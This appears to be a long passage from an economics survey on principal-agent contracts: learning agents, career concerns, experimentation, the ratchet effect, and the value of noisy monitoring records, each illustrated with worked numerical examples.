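Pay-then-stop doesn't always hurt the agent. Suppose he has the following four actions and the principal uses linear contracts.

| Action | Cost | Expected value | Lowest share at which he takes it | Principal's profit at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 1/10 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 1/2 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 3/4 | 8 |

The best fixed share is 1/10, which earns the principal 9 a round and leaves the agent nothing. Against a mean-based agent, she does better by paying a share of 3/4 for two-thirds of the game and nothing for the last third. He takes action 4 while she pays and action 3 afterwards. She averages (2/3) × 8 + (1/3) × 16, or about 10.7 a round. He gains 8 a round while she pays, then loses 4 a round, for an average of 4.

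A no-swap-regret learner would have gained nothing here, because the principal would have offered him a share of 1/10 throughout. By using the cruder method, the agent makes it worthwhile for her to pay for very productive work early on, and he keeps some of the benefit. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that with n actions, the principal can do better than under the best fixed contract by a factor of up to order n, and the agent by up to order log n. The result survives small changes to the values in their examples, but they don't estimate how common such cases are in practice.

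### An uncertain end date

The principal also has to know when the game will end. Suppose she plans for 1,200 rounds in the three-action example. If the game ends after 600, she has earned 1/3 per round, the same as under the best fixed contract. If it continues beyond round 1,200 and she still pays nothing, the agent stops working, and by round 1,500 her average has fallen back to 1/3.

The principal could instead start paying slightly more than 1/3 from round 1,200. The agent would continue with action 2, and she would keep her lead of 100 over the best fixed contract. But that lead would shrink as a share of the fixed contract's total profit, from 25 percent at round 1,200 to 12.5 percent at round 2,400 and 2.5 percent at round 12,000. Her extra profit comes from letting the agent's average pay fall, so to earn more of it she would first have to raise that average again, which is expensive.

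Guruganesh and colleagues prove a version of this for a principal who knows only the earliest and latest possible end dates. For any percentage advantage, if the latest date is a large enough multiple of the earliest, no plan can guarantee that advantage at every date in between. In the three-action example, their proof rules out a guaranteed 10 percent advantage when the latest date is more than about 150 times the earliest, though the guarantee may become impossible at a much smaller multiple. They also show that if the trick works at all, some small advantage is possible for any range of dates.

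### General bounds for a learning agent

In *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, Tao Lin and Yiling Chen work out how close the principal's profit comes to that of the best fixed contract when she and the agent have a limited number of rounds. Their results cover contracts, Stackelberg games and other problems in which the agent has no private information.

The lower bound applies to any no-regret learner. The principal uses a single contract and needs to know only a limit on the agent's regret, not his algorithm. Suppose his regret averages 0.01 a round. If she pays only just enough for the action she wants, another action is almost as good for him, and he could take it every time without exceeding that limit. She should therefore add a margin to the payment. If the margin means the wrong action leaves him 0.1 worse off, he can take it in at most a tenth of the rounds.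 The margin costs her about 0.1 a round, and his remaining mistakes can cost her about as much again. A larger margin would cost more and a smaller one would allow more mistakes, so her loss is roughly the square root of his average regret.

The upper bound applies to no-swap-regret learners. The principal can exceed the best fixed contract only by an amount proportional to the agent's average swap regret, which would be about 0.01 here instead of 0.1. The proof shows that a small change to her contracts would make his behaviour an exact best response, and she can't beat the best fixed contract when he best-responds exactly.

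A learning agent can therefore hurt the principal by much more than he can help her. If his regret is exactly √T, the constants in Lin and Chen's theorem imply that her possible gain in the three-action example falls below 0.1 a round after about 14,000 rounds, while her possible loss falls below 0.1 only after about 370 million. These are worst-case figures, and she will probably lose far less to an agent who isn't trying to hurt her. Lin and Chen prove that the square root is unavoidable in general, but their example involves persuasion, in which the principal influences the agent by choosing what to tell him, rather than contracts.

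The upper bound can fail if the agent has private information. In an auction, for instance, only the buyer knows what the item is worth to him, and a seller can sometimes exploit even a no-swap-regret buyer.

### An agent who misunderstands the job

An agent may also respond badly because he is wrong about what his actions lead to. *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent who best-responds to his mistaken beliefs about a project with several steps. The principal, who knows the true probabilities, finds the cheapest contract with the usual linear program, using the agent's beliefs to predict his actions and the true probabilities to calculate what she will pay.

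Suppose careful work costs the agent 0.5 and produces an outstanding result one time in ten, while careless work never does. If he believes that careful work produces an outstanding result half the time, a promise of 1 for such a result is enough to make him work carefully. He expects to receive 0.5 on average, but the principal pays only 0.1. Yılmaz and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations averaged over 20 random problems. The principal promised more to a mistaken agent than to an agent who shared her beliefs about the project, but she actually paid the mistaken agent less and earned more.

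A principal who doesn't know what the agent believes can start with a list of possible beliefs and rule some out by watching his choices. The results of his work don't help her directly, because they follow the true probabilities whatever he believes. In simulations, she had about 300 possible sets of beliefs on her list and observed 200 projects. When each project had three steps and the agent's real beliefs were on the list, she identified them reliably. With one step per project, she sometimes settled on the wrong beliefs because the agent rarely or never faced the choices that would have distinguished them from his real ones. When his real beliefs weren't on the list, she never settled on a single set, although she lost less if the list contained similar ones.

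Yılmaz and colleagues offer no theorem about how fast this learning works. Their principal sees every action and knows every cost, and they leave hidden actions to future work. Their agent never corrects his mistake, though over 200 projects he would have many chances to notice that he earns less than he expected.

### An agent who holds out for better terms

The worker in the second section planned ahead when he pretended to need 0.75 for careful work, although 0.625 was enough. *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) presents a method for a principal who faces such an agent and does not see the agent's actions or rewards.

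In this model, the agent draws a new private type at random in each round, which affects what he wants and what his work is worth to the principal. She announces a menu with one entry for each type. He reports a type, truthfully or not, and she acts according to the entry for that type. He then takes a hidden action, and she sees her own reward. He knows her method in advance and can plan his lies around it, while she doesn't know his payoffs, how common each type is, or how many rounds there will be.

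The first is delay. The principal waits before she uses what she learns, so a lie today can't improve the agent's terms for some time. This works because, by assumption, the agent cares less about the future than the principal does.

The worker in the second section, for example, gains 0.125 in every later round by pretending to need 0.75. If he values each round 10 percent less than the one before, the pretence is worth up to 1.25 to him today. Working carelessly at a payment just below 0.75 loses him at most 0.1, so he pretends. If his behaviour can't affect his pay for 50 rounds, the pretence is worth only 1.25 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.006. He will still work carelessly at payments below about 0.633, where doing so loses him less than 0.006, but he has no reason to pretend at higher payments, so the client's estimate will be wrong by less than 0.01.

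The second idea is to learn the agent's preferences from his reports. Suppose the client has three contracts, with a flat fee, a small bonus and a large bonus. Given the action the agent would choose under each, they are worth 1, 2 and 4 to him. She offers him a choice between the small bonus for certain and a lottery that gives the large bonus with probability q and the flat fee otherwise. The lottery is worth 1 + 3q to him, so he prefers it to the small bonus when q is above 1/3.

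The client can find this switching point by binary search. She then knows how the agent values her contracts without knowing what he does under any of them.

Wu, Zhong and Yang use a more general version of this search, which they call a sector test. They represent each type's preferences as a direction in space, described by a list of angles. Each test divides the possible values of an angle into sectors and uses the agent's reports to find the most likely sector. Because the agent's type changes from round to round, the principal gets several values for each angle, and she uses a matching procedure to work out which values belong to the same type. The number of rounds she needs grows only as a power of the logarithm of the precision she wants.

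The third idea is that she uses these estimates optimistically for her own rewards, so she tries options that might turn out to be good, but pessimistically for the agent's incentives. She designs the menu with a safety margin so that he still prefers to tell the truth if her estimates are slightly wrong.

Together these give regret of about √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is much better than the settled rate for outcomes alone, which gets close to T when there are many outcomes. Wu, Zhong and Yang attribute the improvement to the extra information in the agent's reports. Another reason is that their principal chooses from a finite list of options, while the settled rate is for a principal who searches all possible contracts. She could approximate that search with a very long list, but the constants hidden in the √T bound would then grow. The method requires that no two types have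 the same preferences and that some menu makes truthful reporting strictly better for every type.

The delay is more practical when the agent is more impatient. If each job has a 10 percent chance of being his last, a delay of 44 jobs reduces the weight he puts on later pay to 1 percent. For an employee who discounts the future by 5 percent a year, the same reduction would require a delay of about 90 years.

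### The No Learning Theorem

If the agent is as patient as the principal, the principal may gain nothing by learning about him. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "No Learning Theorem" for a well-known result about a shop that sells repeatedly to one buyer. The buyer's value for the product never changes, and the shop knows only how likely each value is. If the buyer is patient and plans ahead, no pricing policy earns more than charging the best single-round price every time, even if the shop can commit to the policy in advance. Similar results go back at least to Baron and Besanko's work on regulated firms.

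The result also covers a worker who can only accept or refuse a job. Suppose the job is worth 1 to the client and costs the worker either 0.2 or 0.5, with equal probability. The worker knows his cost, and it stays the same for 1,000 rounds. If the client pays 0.5 every round, the worker always accepts and she earns 500. If she pays 0.2, only a low-cost worker accepts and she earns 400 on average.

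She can't do better by finding out which kind of worker she has. A low-cost worker can always imitate a high-cost one, which gains him an extra 0.3 on every job she would give to a high-cost worker, so she has to leave him at least that much to get him to reveal himself. Each job she offers on high-cost terms earns her 0.5 if the worker has a high cost and costs her 0.3 if he doesn't. She gains on average, so she should offer these terms in every round. She then earns 500, the same as she would have earned without learning anything.

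The limit disappears if the worker is impatient. Suppose the client offers 0.21 for the first 50 rounds. If the worker ever accepts, she pays him 0.21 for the rest of the game, and if he refuses all 50 times, she pays 0.5 from then on. A patient low-cost worker gains 10 in total by accepting and 285 by refusing, so he refuses, and the client earns 475 from either kind of worker. A low-cost worker who values each round 10 percent less than the last gains 0.1 by accepting and about 0.016 by refusing, so he accepts at once. The client then earns 790 from a low-cost worker and 475 from a high-cost one, or about 632 on average.

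So one difference between this theorem and *Learning to Lead* is what they assume about patience. Albert and colleagues note that several other positive results about learning in pricing and Stackelberg games also assume an agent who is less patient than the principal.

The two results also address different questions. The principal in *Learning to Lead* starts out knowing almost nothing and tries to do as well as a principal who knows how common each type is and what each type wants. The shop in the No Learning Theorem already knows this and tries to do even better by discovering which type it faces. The table also includes Albert and colleagues' own result, which concerns Stackelberg games.

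| | *Learning to Lead* | No Learning Theorem | Albert and colleagues' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's type | Changes every round | Fixed | Fixed |
| Does the principal know how common each type is, and what it wants? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's patience | Less than the principal's | Equal | Equal |
| What the principal sees | Reports and her own rewards | Whether he buys | His actions |
| Result | She nearly matches the best single-round policy | She can't beat it | She can beat it in most games |

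Albert and colleagues argue that pricing is an unusual case. They draw the payoffs of a Stackelberg game at random and assume a fully patient agent whose type is fixed. The probability that the principal can profit from learning approaches 1 as the number of possible types grows.

For example, suppose half of all workers do good work only in the morning and the other half only in the evening, and each prefers the shift that suits him. If the client uses the same shift for everyone, half the work is bad. If she watches a worker's first few shifts and then gives him the one that suits him, both gain and he has no reason to mislead her. In pricing, by contrast, every buyer wants a lower price, which comes at the seller's expense.

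Real contract problems probably fall somewhere in between. Every worker wants more money, as every buyer wants a lower price, but one worker may prefer a bonus for speed and another a bonus for accuracy. We can't tell from a result about random payoffs which kind of problem is more common. The result also depends on judging the principal by her average profit. Albert and colleagues cite work by Balseiro and others, who found that a principal who instead wants the best worst-case guarantee should, under certain conditions, use the same policy every round.

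Finding the best policy is computationally hard in general. Among the simpler policies tested in simulations, one that learns only during the first few rounds and then uses what it has learned did almost as well as the best one.

In all three results in the table, the principal can commit in advance to how she will use what she learns. If she can't, the agent has reason to fear that good work now will bring tougher terms later, which economists call the ratchet effect.

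## Theorems on learning about ability or a project while effort is hidden

In most of the last section's models, the agent knew his own costs or preferences and the principal tried to discover them. In other cases, neither side knows the important fact at the start. A new employee may not know how good he will be at the job, and a research team may not know whether its project can succeed. Both sides learn from the results, but the results also depend on effort, which only the agent sees.

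### Working to impress

Bengt Holmström, whose 1979 condition for useful evidence appeared in the first section, also introduced the standard model of a worker's career concerns, in 1982. The worker's output in each period is

output = ability + effort + noise.

Nobody knows the agent's ability, including the agent himself. Employers see his output and compete to hire him, so his wage in each period is the output they expect from him, with no bonus for results. *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (Yildirim, 2026) uses a two-period version, which is enough to show how the model works.

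Suppose that ability averages 10 across workers and has the same precision as the noise. A unit of pay next period is worth 0.9 today, and effort e costs the worker e²/2.

1. In the second period he has nobody left to impress, so he makes no effort. His wage is the employers' estimate of his ability.
2. To form that estimate, employers subtract the effort they expect from his first-period output. Because the precisions are equal, they then take the midpoint between the result and 10.
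3. An extra unit of effort in the first period therefore raises the estimate, and his next wage, by 1/2. That is worth 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45 today.
4. An extra unit of effort costs him e, so he stops at e = 0.45. The efficient level is 1, because each unit of effort produces one unit of output.

Employers can do this calculation too. His output averages 10.45, they subtract 0.45, and on average they estimate his ability correctly. But he would be worse off if he stopped working. With no effort, his output would average 10, employers would still subtract 0.45, and on average they would put his ability at 9.775. His next wage would fall by 0.225, a loss worth about 0.20 today, while he would save an effort cost of about 0.10.

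In a longer career, early output affects more of the later wages. By the same method, effort over three periods is 0.72, 0.30 and 0. Over ten periods, it starts at about 1.35, above the efficient level, and falls to about 0.49 in the fifth period and zero in the last. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected some mathematical errors in Holmström's paper, but the results remain qualitatively the same.

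### What other employers see and expect

In this model, the market in effect gives the worker a share of his output, as a linear contract would. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (Echenique and Li, 2025) studies an evaluator who can increase that share by paying for more accurate assessments. If less noise raised the weight on output from 0.5 to 0.8, first-period effort in the two-period example would rise from 0.45 to 0.72.

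Other kinds of information can weaken the incentive. Suppose a worker's ability and his colleague's have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the same manager hired them. Employers who see both outputs treat the colleague's result as evidence of the worker's ability. They reduce the weight on the worker's own output from 0.5 to about 0.47, and his effort drops from 0.45 to 0.42. Yildirim shows that a principal can avoid this loss with confidential ratings, where each worker's potential employers see only his own rating. When output and the prior on ability are equally precise, the best rating reports only the worker's own output. If output is noisier, the rating should give him some credit for his colleague's success, and if output is more precise, the rating should mark him down for that success.

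The example also assumes that employers correctly predict effort. *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* (Gan and Li, 2025) shows that employers' expectations can become self-fulfilling when effort changes how much they can learn about ability from a result. Suppose half of all workers are able. With effort, an able worker succeeds 80 percent of the time and a less able one 40 percent. Without effort, both succeed 20 percent of the time. Effort costs 0.2, and the worker's later pay equals the probability that other employers assign to his being able.

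If those employers expect effort, a success raises that probability to 2/3 and a failure lowers it to 1/4. Effort makes success 40 percentage points more likely on average, so it raises the worker's expected later pay by about 0.17, and a bonus of just over 0.08 for success covers the rest of his cost of effort. If they expect no effort, success reveals nothing about ability, and he needs a bonus of 0.5.

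Gan and Li find that it is cheaper for the current employer to offer similar workers different bonuses, spread between the two figures, than to offer everyone 0.5 to be safe. Because some bonuses are high, outside employers believe that at least some workers are making an effort. Success therefore improves a worker's reputation, so lower bonuses are enough to motivate the others. This works only if outsiders know the spread of bonuses but not which one each worker received.

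### A project that may be impossible

A second group of models, which began with Bergemann and Hege (1998), concerns a project that may not be feasible. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) is a leading example. In slides for an earlier version, Halac and colleagues describe Netflix hiring a firm to make its film recommendations 10 percent more accurate, when nobody knows whether this is possible in the time available.

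Suppose a project has an even chance of being good. Each attempt costs the agent 0.1. It succeeds 40 percent of the time if the project is good and never if it is bad. Success is worth 1 to the principal and ends the project. After one failed attempt, the probability that the project is good falls to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.375.

| Attempt | Probability that the project is good | Chance of success | Expected value minus cost |
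|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.265 | 0.106 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.178 | 0.071 | −0.029 |

Giving up after three failures is therefore efficient. A principal who could see the agent's effort would reimburse him for each attempt, stop after the third, and keep the whole expected surplus of 0.144.

Now suppose the principal can't see effort. If the agent does nothing in the first period, she sees only that the project hasn't succeeded. She assumes he tried and failed, so she lowers her estimate to 0.375. He knows nobody has tested the project, so his estimate stays at 0.5.

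The agent benefits from this difference in beliefs. Assume limited liability, and suppose the principal pays only a bonus for success and wants two attempts. For the second attempt, she must offer at least 0.1/0.15 = 0.667, which just covers the cost of effort for an agent who tried the first time. An agent who shirked still has a 20 percent chance of success, so he expects to gain 0.2 × 0.667 − 0.1 = 0.033. The principal must make the first attempt worth at least that much to him, which also requires a bonus of 0.667. If she wanted only one attempt, a bonus of 0.5 would be enough.

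| Attempts allowed | Bonus for success | Total surplus | Agent's expected gain | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.140 | 0.033 | 0.107 |
| 3 | 0.944 | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.022 |

The principal does best to stop after two attempts, although three would maximize the surplus. The third attempt would add only 0.004 to the surplus but 0.089 to the agent's gain, which economists call a rent. The agent earns this rent even though he never shirks, because the contract has to make working as attractive as shirking.

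Hörner and Samuelson (2013), in *Incentives for experimenting agents*, describe a dynamic agency cost. The more the agent can hope to earn after a failure, the more the principal has to pay him to avoid failing today. Their principal can't commit to her future actions. In the most efficient equilibria, the agent experiments as much as possible at first, when his effort is most valuable, and then both parties switch to the worst equilibrium. Hörner and Samuelson explain that the switch makes early effort cheaper to motivate because the agent has less to look forward to if he fails.

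In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), the agent's effort is hidden, and so is his choice of which approaches to explore. A contract that guides this choice pays him early, whereas standard contracts that deter shirking tend to pay him late.

### When the agent knows his own ability

Without limited liability, hidden effort alone causes no loss in this model. As in the first section's example, the principal can sell the agent the project, here for 0.144, and he then makes the efficient three attempts. Halac and colleagues show that she does worse if he also has private knowledge of his ability, meaning his chance of success per attempt on a good project.

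The efficient number of attempts can rise and then fall as ability increases. With the same prior and costs as before, it is two for an agent whose chance of success on each attempt at a good project is 25 percent, three at 40 percent, and two again at 80 percent. Higher ability makes each attempt at a good project more likely to succeed, but it also makes each failure stronger evidence that the project is bad.

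The principal can pay the agent an advance and charge a penalty if the agent hasn't succeeded by a deadline. Halac and colleagues compare this to a publisher who reclaims an author's advance if the book doesn't arrive. Suppose one agent in five has a 40 percent chance of success and the others have a 25 percent chance. An able agent could take the contract meant for the others and pay the penalty less often than they would. He gains about 0.10 if that contract allows two attempts and 0.06 if it allows one. The principal has to leave him the same amount under his own contract, or he will take the other one.

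Letting the less able agents make a second attempt adds 0.005 to the average surplus per agent but raises the average rent by about 0.008. The principal therefore stops them after one attempt instead of the efficient two, while the able agents still make all three of theirs. Halac and colleagues prove more generally that the able agent works for the efficient length of time and the less able agent works for no longer than is efficient.

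The result doesn't hold in every model of experimentation. In *Learning from Failures*, the principal also chooses the scale of production, and she can sometimes reduce the agent's rent by letting him experiment longer than is efficient.

### Reports and private findings

Kwon (2017) proves in *Mechanism Design with Moral Hazard* that the principal gains nothing by asking the agent how promising the project looks if the two start equally uncertain and see the same results. When the agent works as planned, the principal already knows what he believes. His belief differs from hers only if he has shirked, and the best contract already makes shirking unattractive.

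The agent may also see evidence that the principal doesn't, such as a promising microscope reading. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (Li, 2026) studies a finding that proves the project is good but isn't itself a success. In the paper's example, the project is initially good with probability 3/4. Each period of work costs the agent 1 and succeeds with probability 1/2 if the project is good and 1/10 if it isn't. Work on a good project produces a finding with probability 1/10.

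If both parties could see the finding, the principal would offer 3.68 for success in each of the first three periods, but only 2 once a finding showed the project was good. An agent who alone sees the finding would hide it to keep the higher bonus. Li proves that the principal then does best to ignore reports and announce fixed bonuses of 3.57, 3.61 and 3.68 for the first three periods and 2 for every later one. After the third period, only an agent with a finding considers it worth continuing. The US National Institutes of Health funds medical research in a broadly similar way. It uses annual progress reports to decide whether a project should continue, but generally sets each year's amount in advance.

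The same contract is still best if the finding comes with unforgeable proof, because the agent can still withhold it. A tamper-proof laboratory record would therefore not help this principal if the agent decided whether to show it to her. A record of his effort would be much more useful. Li shows that a principal who can pay for effort directly keeps the entire surplus, even if she never sees the findings.

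### The ratchet effect

The ratchet effect in the last section arose because the agent knew something that he wanted to hide. Bhaskar and Mailath (2018), in *The Curse of Long Horizons*, show that it can also arise when both parties start out equally ignorant. For example, a firm installs a new machine, and neither the firm nor the worker knows how hard it is to use. The firm can't commit to future pay, so it sets new terms each period based on what it has learned.

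In one numerical example, a worker who makes an effort gets a good result 75 percent of the time if the job is easy and 50 percent if it is hard. Without effort, the figures are 50 and 25 percent. Suppose the worker and the firm both start out believing there is a 50 percent chance that the job is easy, and the firm expects effort.

| Result | Firm's new belief that the job is easy | Belief of a worker who secretly shirked |
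|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Bad | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Whatever the result, the worker who shirked is more optimistic than the firm. He knows that a good result came without effort, or that a bad one was partly due to his shirking. In the next period, the firm offers terms that would just satisfy a worker who shared its belief. The worker who shirked expects good results more often than the firm does, so he expects to gain from these terms. With one period left, his expected gain equals one-fifteenth of the cost of effort.

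To deter him, the firm has to widen the gap between his rewards for good and bad results. But a wider gap makes optimism more valuable, so he gains more by shirking in the period before, and the firm has to widen that period's gap even more. In the example, each additional period raises his possible gain from shirking at the start by at least a fifteenth of the cost of effort. If 15 periods are still to come, the gap in the first period must be at least twice as wide as it would be if there were only one period.

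Bhaskar and Mailath prove that, if the firm always wants effort, the problem doesn't fade in a long relationship, even though both sides eventually learn how hard the job is. The result requires a condition on the probabilities, which this example meets. Because the worker dislikes risk, a wider gap in pay forces the firm to pay him more on average. If the relationship is long enough, the firm does better to accept shirking in some periods.

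The best choice of when to ask for effort can vary erratically with the number of periods. With the same probabilities, Bhaskar and Mailath consider a series of firms that each employ the worker for one period. If the first firm puts the chance of an easy job at 0.65, it asks for effort when the series lasts one, two or four periods, but not three or five. The worker's optimism is valuable only if later firms also ask for effort, so the first firm's decision depends on whether they will.

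The problem gets worse if the worker can vary his effort continuously. Bhaskar, in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, points out that the steeper rewards that deter shirking also tempt the worker to overwork in the first period, because he can quit if the firm concludes that the job is easy. The firm therefore can't get him to exert any intermediate level of effort in that period.

In these results learning discourages effort, whereas in Holmström's it encourages effort. A worker with career concerns wants to look able because other employers will then pay him more, while the worker with the new machine wants the job to look hard because his own firm will then offer easier terms. Bhaskar and Mailath show that learning can either encourage or discourage effort in their model, depending on how much good results improve the worker's options elsewhere.

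### What happens without a shared prior

All these calculations require the principal and the agent to start with the same beliefs, or at least the principal to know the agent's. In the project example, suppose the principal starts with a probability of 0.5 that the project is good and offers a bonus of 0.667 for up to two attempts, but the agent starts with a probability of only 0.4. He makes the first attempt. After it fails, he thinks a second attempt has about an 11 percent chance of success. The bonus is then worth about 0.08 to him, less than his cost of 0.1, so he stops trying. When the principal sees no success in the second period, she lowers her estimate from 0.375 to 0.265, although the agent didn't make a second attempt.

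More data won't necessarily correct a market's mistaken belief about a worker's ability. Echenique and Li study a market that is certain, but wrong, about a worker's average ability and learns only how productive his effort is. If it underestimates his ability, it attributes his surprisingly good results to productive effort. An evaluator who values effort then assesses him more closely, so he works harder, and the market never discovers its mistake. Echenique and Li use this to explain how stereotypes can survive years of good performance.

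The regret bounds in earlier sections don't require a prior, but most need many rounds in which the same contract produces the same average behaviour. This condition fails when a project ends with its first success, or when a worker's effort falls as his reputation becomes settled. A platform that commissions thousands of similar projects could treat each whole project as one round and learn which schedule of bonuses works best, provided that each agent works on only one project. If the same agent returns, the platform needs a method for agents who plan ahead, such as the one in *Learning to Lead*.

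Halac and colleagues cite 2013 work by Chassang on contracts that don't depend on the details of the environment. These contracts aren't optimal, but they guarantee a certain level of efficiency if the relationship is long and both parties are patient.

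## What a noisy record of the action is worth: theory

A truck's tracker, a program's log or a supervisor who looks in from time to time gives a principal less than full sight of the action but more than the outcome alone. Holmstrom worked out when such evidence is worth using in a contract. It is worth using if and only if it tells the principal something about the action that the outcome doesn't, a result that economists call the informativeness principle. Suppose the principal sees an outcome x and a signal y after the agent takes action a. The signal is worthless exactly when

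probability of x and y given a = g(x, y) × h(x, a),

because the action then affects only h, which doesn't involve the signal.

*Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström 2016) illustrates this with burglary insurance. Suppose good locks make a break-in less likely but don't change how much a burglar takes. The insurer should then charge a fixed deductible after any break-in and cover the rest of the loss, because the size of the loss is no evidence about the locks. Evidence about luck can be useful too. In an example from the 1979 paper, a repairman's pay depends on how long a machine runs, but the machine may also stop because of a part outside his control. If the owner can tell which part failed, she should pay him more for the same running time when the fault wasn't his.

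Even a very noisy signal has some value if it costs nothing to collect. The principal can make pay depend on it slightly, which gives the agent some incentive and adds hardly any risk. Holmstrom's proof considers only small changes in effort, but *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a condition under which the result also holds for an agent who might switch to a very different action.

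The original result is about an agent who dislikes risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that the principal gains nothing from monitoring a risk-neutral agent, since she could sell him the project, as in the first section. Limited liability rules out that sale, so a record of the action can be valuable even when the agent is risk-neutral.

### A log that is right nine times in ten

Suppose effort costs a risk-neutral agent c, and a job succeeds with probability 0.8 if he works and 0.4 if he shirks. If the principal pays b for a success, the agent works when 0.8b − c ≥ 0.4b, so b must be at least 2.5c. At that minimum, she expects to pay 0.8 × 2.5c = 2c, twice what the effort costs him.

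Suppose the principal also has a log that reads "worked" with probability 0.9 if he works and 0.1 if he shirks, independently of whether the job succeeds. She pays w only if the job succeeds and the log reads "worked", which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 if he works and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 if he shirks. He works when 0.72w − c ≥ 0.04w, so w must be at least 1.47c. At that minimum, she expects to pay 0.72 × 1.47c, or about 1.06c.

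The log saves her 0.94c, all of which comes from the agent, whose surplus falls from c to 0.06c. He would therefore prefer a job without a log, if she still offered it. Effort adds 0.4 to the chance of success, so she will pay for it only if a success is worth at least 5c to her without the log, or 2.65c with it. If a success is worth between these two amounts, she will pay for effort only with the log, and both sides gain from having it.

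### The general formula

Let π be the probability of some combination of outcome and log entry if the agent works, and p its probability if he shirks. The likelihood ratio, L = π/p, measures how strongly the combination points to work. If the principal pays only for that combination, the payment has to be at least c/(π − p). Multiplying by π gives

expected pay = c / (1 − 1/L).

A success alone has a likelihood ratio of 2, which gives 2c. A success with a log that reads "worked" has a ratio of 18, which gives 1.06c.

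With two levels of effort, it is cheapest to pay only for the combination of outcome and signal with the highest ratio. Each unit of expected pay for a combination with ratio L gives the agent 1 − 1/L units of incentive to work, so moving pay to a combination with a higher ratio gives more incentive for the same money. Dütting and colleagues explain this result for ordinary outcomes, and *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) proves it for outcomes combined with signals.

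The ratios for independent pieces of evidence multiply, so the ratio of 18 is 2 from the outcome times 9 from the log. A second independent log of the same quality would raise it to 162, but expected pay would fall only from 1.06c to 1.01c. *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (2014) points out that the informativeness principle doesn't give the size of the benefit from a better signal, which a principal needs to know before she buys one. The formula gives that size in this simple case.

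### Informative records with no value

Holmstrom notes that many organisations investigate only bad results, and in his model, checking the log only when a job fails still has some value. Chaigneau and colleagues show that under limited liability it may have none, because the agent already gets nothing for a failure and the principal can't pay him less if the log shows that he shirked.

Suppose the log is right only 80 percent of the time. A failure logged as "worked" has probability 0.16 if the agent works and 0.12 if he shirks, a ratio of 1.33. This is below the ratio of 2 for a success alone, so the principal should ignore the log after failures, and she still expects to pay 2c. If she reads the log after successes instead, the ratio for a success logged as "worked" is 8, and she expects to pay 1.14c.

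With the more accurate log, the ratio after a failure is 3. If the principal could read that log only after failures, then under the formula she would pay only when the job failed and the agent seemed to have worked. Her expected payment would be 1.5c, but the agent might then work hard and deliberately spoil the job at the end, which the model does not allow for.

Chaigneau and colleagues also consider a principal who can't pay more than the output is worth. If better output is stronger evidence of effort, she pays the agent nothing when output is below some threshold and the whole output when it is above. A signal then helps her only if it is informative about effort when output is at the threshold, where it can change whether she pays the agent. Investigating very low or very high output doesn't help her.

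### A shirker who forges the log

Suppose a shirker tries to forge the log. If the forgery succeeds, the log shows "worked" 90 percent of the time, just as an honest worker's log does. If it fails, the log shows "worked" 10 percent of the time, as before.

| Chance that forgery succeeds | Chance that a shirker's log reads "worked" | Likelihood ratio | Payment needed | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
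| 0 | 10% | 18 | 1.47c | 1.06c |
| 1/4 | 30% | 6 | 1.67c | 1.20c |
| 1/2 | 50% | 3.6 | 1.92c | 1.38c |
| 3/4 | 70% | 2.57 | 2.27c | 1.64c |
| 1 | 90% | 2 | 2.78c | 2.00c |

When forgery always succeeds, the log is no evidence of effort, and the principal pays as much as she would without it. But the saving from the log shrinks fairly slowly as forgery succeeds more often, and half of it remains even when forgery succeeds nearly two times in three.

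The principal keeps that saving only if she knows how good the forgers are. If she believes nobody can forge the log and pays 1.47c, the agent is only just willing to work, so even a small chance of a successful forgery makes him shirk. Her success rate then drops from 80 to 40 percent. She can protect herself by paying somewhat more than the minimum.

Suppose instead that forgery always succeeds but costs the shirker k. He then has the same log as a worker but half as many successes, so if a worker's expected pay is P, the shirker's is P/2. He prefers to work when P − c ≥ P/2 − k, or P ≥ 2(c − k). Each unit added to the cost of forgery therefore lowers the expected pay needed to induce work by two units, until that pay reaches 1.06c. The log then has its full value, even though forging it costs only 0.47c, less than half the cost of doing the work.

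### Paying to inspect

Now suppose there is no log, but the principal can hire an inspector who is right 80 percent of the time about whether the agent worked. If she has every success inspected and pays only when the inspector reports that the agent worked, expected pay falls from 2c to 1.14c. Since 80 percent of jobs succeed and are inspected, she gains if each inspection costs less than about 1.07c.

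Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues study such contracts in *Clause for Concern*. The principal gets a first result for free, such as whether a program compiles, and may then pay for a second opinion, such as an expert's review of the code. The contract specifies which first results she will inspect and what she will pay the agent in each case. If the agent has n actions, she never needs to inspect more than n − 1 of the possible first results. In the example, he has two actions and she inspects only successes.

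With many actions, working out what to inspect can be very hard, because each shortcut may be visible only in certain places and the principal wants the smallest set of places that exposes every shortcut. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, proves that even finding a contract close to the best one is computationally intractable in general. The problem becomes tractable if there are few actions, or if the second opinion is independent of the first result and the principal wants the most costly action.

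Inspection can also use up all that the principal would gain from good work. In an example from both papers, good work costs the agent 1 and is worth 2, but the free result reveals nothing and an inspection costs 1. To get good work, the principal must pay the agent 1 and spend 1 on the inspection, which leaves her nothing.

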